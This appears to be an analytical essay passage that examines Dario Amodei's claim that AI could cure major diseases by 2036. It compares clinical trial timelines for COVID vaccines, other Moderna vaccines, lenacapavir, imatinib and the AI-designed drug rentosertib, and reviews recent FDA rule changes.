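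The 2024 essay also made ambitious predictions about disease, but it counted its 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI. The video set a deadline of 2036. For four groups of diseases to become relics by then, treatments would have to pass their trials and reach almost everyone who needed them. Amodei's example of polio shows how slowly even a good vaccine can reach everyone. Anthropic's founders were more careful in their letter to investors, where they wrote that AI could bring cures "within reach".

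Some prominent critics rejected the timeline without explaining why. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible. According to Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI或在十年内攻克癌症、心脏病、精神疾病* (2026), he accepted that AI could bring benefits, but wondered whether Amodei knew nothing about medicine or was deliberately misleading the public. Melinda Chu, a doctor who researches medical AI, accused him of hyping the share sale. Amodei did have a financial reason to sound optimistic, but that doesn't settle whether he was right.

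Other critics objected that trials take too long. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) gives this as the medical community's main objection. Marcus (2026), a fierce critic of the claim, collected several such responses from social media in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, though he chose hostile ones. Rich Law wrote that drugs need five to eight years in the clinic. Rod Wong, a doctor who expects AI to shorten timelines a lot, said developers still can't skip animal studies, manufacturing or clinical trials. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer-drug company, said a drug entering trials now would reach patients in the 2030s. He thought it more realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic condition, like HIV.

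These estimates come from experience with existing drugs, and much better drugs might get through trials faster. Even so, the deadline leaves little time to try again after a failure. If each round of trials took five years, Law's lower figure, two successive rounds would take the whole decade, and researchers would have to start the first immediately.

Another objection is that scientists don't understand the diseases well enough. Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, wrote that "the map of biology is still largely a blank page". In October he had suggested that humans might know only 10% of biology, according to Sina's *礼来CEO：AI制药路还很长，人类可能只掌握10%的生物学知识* (2026). Law put the share of biology for which data exist at under 1%. Both figures are impressions rather than measurements, but the problem is serious. If researchers don't know what to target in Alzheimer's disease,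 faster trials will only show sooner that their drugs don't work.

Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, doubted AI's record in drug discovery. Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI firms and that none had independently produced a viable drug. This is a stronger reason to doubt the tools Vertex tried than to doubt powerful AI.

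Ricks also pointed to trials, calling randomised proof in humans "the long pole in the tent", meaning the part that takes longest. He expected steady, incremental progress. Amodei partly agreed later that month, after Anthropic's shares began trading. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* quotes him as saying that "all we have are early results" and that experiments and clinical trials "will still take time", although AI could speed them up substantially. These remarks are much closer to his 2024 essay than to the investor video.

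## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Amodei and his critics agree that human trials take time and that AI could shorten parts of the process. They disagree about how much trial time a very effective drug would save. The COVID vaccines support Amodei's side only if their trials were fast because the vaccines worked so well.

### Did effectiveness make the vaccine trials fast?

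Nobody knew how well the mRNA vaccines worked until November 2020. Moderna announced its first efficacy result on 16 November, eight months after injecting its first volunteer and one month before the emergency authorisation. By then the companies had long since chosen the size of their trials, signed up hospitals and started manufacturing. Wellcome Trust's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2022), a study of why development was so fast, found that funders had committed money before they knew the key results.

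Hanney, Wooding and colleagues (2020) explained the speed in advance. In June of that year, in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, they asked how a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. They answered that it would take more money, more work in parallel, more willingness to take risks and better processes. They also noted that lockdowns had stopped much other research, so COVID projects faced less competition for resources.

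High efficacy could still have saved time at the end by letting companies stop counting cases sooner, but it seems to have saved Moderna very little. The placebo group had 185 cases by the final analysis. If the vaccine had been only 60% effective, the vaccinated group would have had about 74, for a total of 259. About 150 would have been enough for a clear result, so a much worse vaccine would probably have had one by 30 November, the day Moderna applied to the FDA.

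Asterisk's *From Warp Speed to 100 Days*, by the statistician Witold Więcek, helps explain this. Infections rose in the autumn, so the trials recorded cases quickly. Więcek also argues that the FDA's two-month follow-up rule made early looks at efficacy largely irrelevant, because it meant the trials would very likely run until November anyway.

Johnson & Johnson's COVID vaccine was about 66% effective against moderate to severe disease. Its phase 3 trial began in September 2020, and the FDA authorised it on 27 February 2021, just over five months later. Moderna's vaccine took just under five months, though Johnson & Johnson had the advantage of testing a single dose. The FDA spent 23 days reviewing Johnson & Johnson's application and 18 reviewing Moderna's, according to *Comparison of COVID-19 Vaccine Approvals at the US Food and Drug Administration*. By contrast, Novavax reported efficacy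 close to that of the mRNA vaccines in January 2021, but it had trouble with manufacturing, and European regulators did not authorise its vaccine until December.

Regulators approved the 2009 swine flu vaccines even faster, 153 days after the first known case by the Wellcome Trust's count. Manufacturers only had to put a new strain into an existing product, and regulators could rely on immune responses instead of waiting for case counts from a large trial. However, flu vaccines usually protect people less well than the mRNA vaccines did in 2020.

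The Wellcome Trust's study lists 32 causes of the speed in 2020, and vaccine efficacy is not among them. This omission is weaker evidence against efficacy's role than it sounds, because the researchers reviewed 683 publications and consulted 88 experts largely to find practices that governments and companies could repeat, and a vaccine's efficacy is not something they can choose. They also rated how well their sources agreed about each cause, not how many months it saved.

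Estimates of the total time saved also vary. The Wellcome Trust says COVID vaccine development was ten times faster than average, while *Comparing research and development, launch, and scale up timelines of 18 vaccines* reports that it was nearly 16 times faster than for the other vaccines in its sample. Neither source divides the time saved among its causes, so the table below sorts the causes without estimating how many months each saved.

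| Cause of speed in 2020 | Where it could come from in an ordinary year |
|---|---|
| Fewer cases needed for a clear result | A better drug |
| Short gaps between phases, quick paperwork and data checks | AI doing the work faster, if hospitals and regulators keep up |
| Years of research on coronaviruses and mRNA | Earlier research, which AI might speed up |
| Overlapping phases and early manufacturing | Public money, or a drug that investors are confident will work |
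| Regulators putting one disease first | More staff, or AI that helps them review |
| High infection rates at trial sites | Little substitute, except deliberate infection for some diseases |
| Emergency authorisation | Nothing, without a declared emergency |

The gaps between phases are the best target for AI. CenterWatch's *IQVIA Institute Analyzes Unprecedented Speed of COVID-19 Vaccine Trials* reports that cutting this idle time was a major factor in the trials' speed. Cleaning trial data can normally take months, according to Więcek. McKinsey's *Fast-forward* reports that regulators processed applications for first human doses in under a week, instead of the typical 30 days. AI could do much of the writing and checking that these steps require, even without a pandemic.

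FDA reviews of COVID vaccines took about three weeks, whereas regulators normally need 3 to 12 months. Wellcome Trust found that this focus on COVID delayed products for other diseases and put heavy pressure on staff. If AI took over part of the reviewers' work, the agency could move faster without causing such delays.

With better drugs, companies might also need less public money to overlap trial phases. In 2020, over $20 billion of public money let them do so, according to PharmaVoice. Więcek thinks it reasonable to assume that a vaccine has more than a 50% chance of failing at each stage. A company that could trust an AI's prediction of a 90% chance of success would have a much stronger reason to pay for overlapping phases itself.

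The COVID trials are a poor demonstration of the argument from effect size, because they would have been fast anyway. This doesn't refute the argument, which matters more when a disease is rarer or a trial is smaller.

### Do other highly effective products move as fast?

Products tested outside an emergency are a better guide. The table gives the main dates for several, with two COVID vaccines for comparison.

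| Product | Main result | First human dose | Pivotal trial began | US decision | First dose to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna COVID vaccine | 94% efficacy | March 2020 | July 2020 | Emergency use December 2020; approval January 2022 | 9 months; 22½ months |
| Johnson & Johnson COVID vaccine | 66% efficacy | July 2020 | September 2020 | Emergency use February 2021 | 7 months |
| Moderna RSV vaccine | 84% efficacy | Autumn 2020 | November 2021 | Approval May 2024 | About 3½ years |
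| Moderna flu vaccine | 27% fewer cases than with an existing vaccine | July 2021 | September 2024 | Approval August 2026 | 5 years |
| Moderna CMV vaccine | 6% to 23% efficacy | Late 2017 | October 2021 | None; trial failed October 2025 | None |
| Lenacapavir, to prevent HIV | No infections among 2,134 women | About 2018 | August 2021 | Approval June 2025 | About 7 years |
| Imatinib, for chronic myeloid leukaemia | Normal blood counts in 53 of 54 patients in an early trial | June 1998 | Late 1999 | Approval May 2001 | Just under 3 years |

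These cases are hand-picked, so they can't give an average. Four of the seven come from one company, and imatinib and lenacapavir are well known because they succeeded. Still, great effectiveness wasn't enough to get a product through in about a year in these cases.

Moderna's vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) is the closest match to its COVID vaccine. It used the same technology, worked almost as well and had an even larger pivotal trial, with about 35,500 people. The first result came 14 months after that trial began, based on 9 cases among vaccinated people and 55 among those given a placebo. RSV illness was much rarer than COVID had been, with roughly 10 cases per 1,000 person-years in the placebo group, compared with 56.5 in Moderna's COVID trial. The RSV vaccine was approved in May 2024, 16 months after its first result, whereas the COVID vaccine received emergency authorisation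 one month after its own.

The flu vaccine was tested against an existing vaccine, so its measured effect was much smaller. Moderna (2025) reported that it was 26.6% more effective than a standard-dose flu shot in adults aged 50 and over. By the formula used earlier for cancer survival, a trial needs about 440 cases to detect a difference of that size. It would need only about 50 to show that a vaccine with 60% efficacy works better than a placebo, but researchers can't easily justify giving older people a placebo when a flu vaccine already exists. Even an excellent new drug can need a large trial if patients already have a fairly good one.

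For people aged 65 and over, the FDA used the accelerated route that Amodei mentions. According to Consultant360's *FDA Approval* (2026), the agency relied on immune responses in a trial of 2,992 adults, and Moderna must still confirm the benefit in a later trial. The approval for people aged 50 to 64 was based on the efficacy trial, which enrolled 40,805 people. Accepting a surrogate endpoint, such as immune response, can therefore save a lot of work even when the measured advantage is modest.

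Moderna's vaccine against cytomegalovirus (CMV), a common virus that can harm babies before birth, shows how long it can take to discover that a vaccine doesn't work. Four years after the phase 3 trial began, the company found that the vaccine barely prevented infection, although its COVID vaccine, which also used mRNA, had succeeded. Powerful AI that could predict such a failure would save researchers years, even if it never shortened a successful trial.

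Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection, is the hardest case for Amodei's argument. In the PURPOSE 1 trial, none of the 2,134 women who received it caught HIV, while 16 of the 1,068 women taking an older daily pill did. The researchers estimated that about 2.4% of similar women without protection would catch HIV each year, which would have meant about 50 infections a year in the lenacapavir group. A difference this large should have become clear within months of the women joining.

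The first efficacy result nevertheless came almost three years after the trial began. The researchers had planned to wait until half the women had completed a year in the trial. The FDA also halted injections for about five months because the drug's solution might react with its glass vials. After the result, the company took six months to apply for approval, and the FDA took another six to decide. AI might have shortened the preparation of the application and perhaps caught the problem with the vials, but the researchers would still have needed at least six months to learn whether each injection protects for that long, as it is supposed to.

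Imatinib is the best example in support of Amodei's view. It blocks the abnormal protein that drives chronic myeloid leukaemia, and patients' blood counts typically returned to normal within four weeks. Researchers could see that it worked in the first small trial. The FDA accepted patients' responses to treatment as evidence, without waiting to see whether they lived longer, and approved the drug less than three months after the company applied. This happened without a pandemic. The large effect saved the most time here because doctors could measure it quickly and regulators accepted the measurement.

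At imatinib's pace, three successive rounds of trials would take almost nine years and barely fit into Amodei's longer window, while at lenacapavir's pace only one round would fit. Both comparisons somewhat overstate the time needed, since researchers can abandon many failures early, but neither drug came close to finishing the whole process in one year.

### Has AI shortened human testing so far?

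Rentosertib is one of the most advanced tests of AI drug discovery. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scarring gradually stiffens the lungs.

*Nature Medicine* published the phase 2a results in 2025. Researchers gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to test safety. They also measured how much air patients could breathe out, which rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 on placebo. The result is encouraging, but each group had only 17 or 18 patients. By the formula given earlier, a trial with groups that small can reliably detect only a very large effect (a *d* of about 1.1), so chance could account for some of the difference.

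Insilico announced that the first patient in its phase 3 trial had received rentosertib on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Healthy volunteers first took the drug around the start of 2022, so human testing and review would take nearly eight years at best, compared with an average of about nine for the vaccines in Pronker and colleagues' dataset.

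Much of that time had little to do with how well the drug worked. Nearly two years passed between Insilico's first report of the phase 2a results, in late 2024, and the first phase 3 patient. One of the COVID vaccine companies took three weeks for the same step. Insilico is much smaller and had no comparable public backing, so AI that invents drugs faster would not have removed the whole delay.

Rentosertib provides little evidence about what powerful AI could do. Insilico designed it several years ago with tools far weaker than today's, and used them mainly for the work before human trials. AI-designed drugs take years to reach patients, so evidence of this kind will always lag behind the technology.

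Other companies are applying AI to the trials themselves. Noetik, a start-up, uses it to predict which cancer patients will respond to a drug. Abhishaike Mahajan, who works there, argues in *AI After Drug Development* that researchers rarely lack ideas for drugs and that most of the difficulty is in testing them. He hopes to cut the failure rate of cancer drugs from 95% to 70%, which would mean six times as many successes from the same number of attempts. He expects the approach to work eventually but doesn't think it clearly has yet.

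Enrolling only the patients who respond to a drug could also make a trial smaller without changing the drug. Suppose a drug has a large effect, with a *d* of 0.8, in a quarter of patients and none in the rest. The average effect is then about 0.2, so a trial that enrolls everyone needs about 525 people per group. If AI could identify the patients who respond, 33 per group would be enough, although researchers would have to screen about four times as many people as they enrolled.

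Mahajan describes two other uses. Unlearn.AI tries to replace some control-group patients with predictions based on earlier trials, and other companies are looking for early signs of benefit in diseases such as Alzheimer's. Both depend on the patchy records of past trials.

### Changes to US rules in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have recently tried to speed up both reviews and trials. In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher for drugs that serve national priorities. The agency aims to decide on these drugs within one or two months of a final application, instead of the usual ten to twelve. This could save most of a year, but only after the trials have finished.

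In February 2026 the FDA's leaders also said they would normally require one pivotal trial, with supporting evidence, instead of two. Companies will spend less and need fewer patients, but they will save less time than it might seem, because they often run the two trials at the same time. Draft guidance from January 2026 encourages Bayesian methods, which let researchers count evidence from earlier studies towards a new trial's result. If that evidence is good, the new trial may need fewer patients.

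The change closest to Amodei's reasoning concerns treatments tailored to people with very rare genetic diseases. In November 2025 the FDA's leaders proposed approving some of them based on results from a few patients, if the treatment corrects a known cause of the disease and the patients clearly improve. A large trial would be impossible for many of these diseases. The FDA has not offered anything similar for common diseases such as Alzheimer's.

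Policy has been less favorable to mRNA vaccines. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects in 2025, and early in 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine, according to CBS News' *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine after initial pushback*. The agency objected that the main trial had not compared the vaccine with the stronger shots recommended for older people. It reversed its decision about a week later, after Moderna amended the application. Neergaard reported in *New kind of flu shot is on the way* that the agency's outside advisers unanimously backed the vaccine in June.

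The flu vaccine also shows how much time faster reviews could save. Moderna had its efficacy result on 30 June 2025 and announced its applications to regulators on 5 January 2026 (Moderna, 2026). The FDA approved the vaccine on 5 August. A two-month review would have saved about five months, and AI might have saved several more by helping to prepare the application. Together, these savings would be less than one of the five years between the first human dose and approval.
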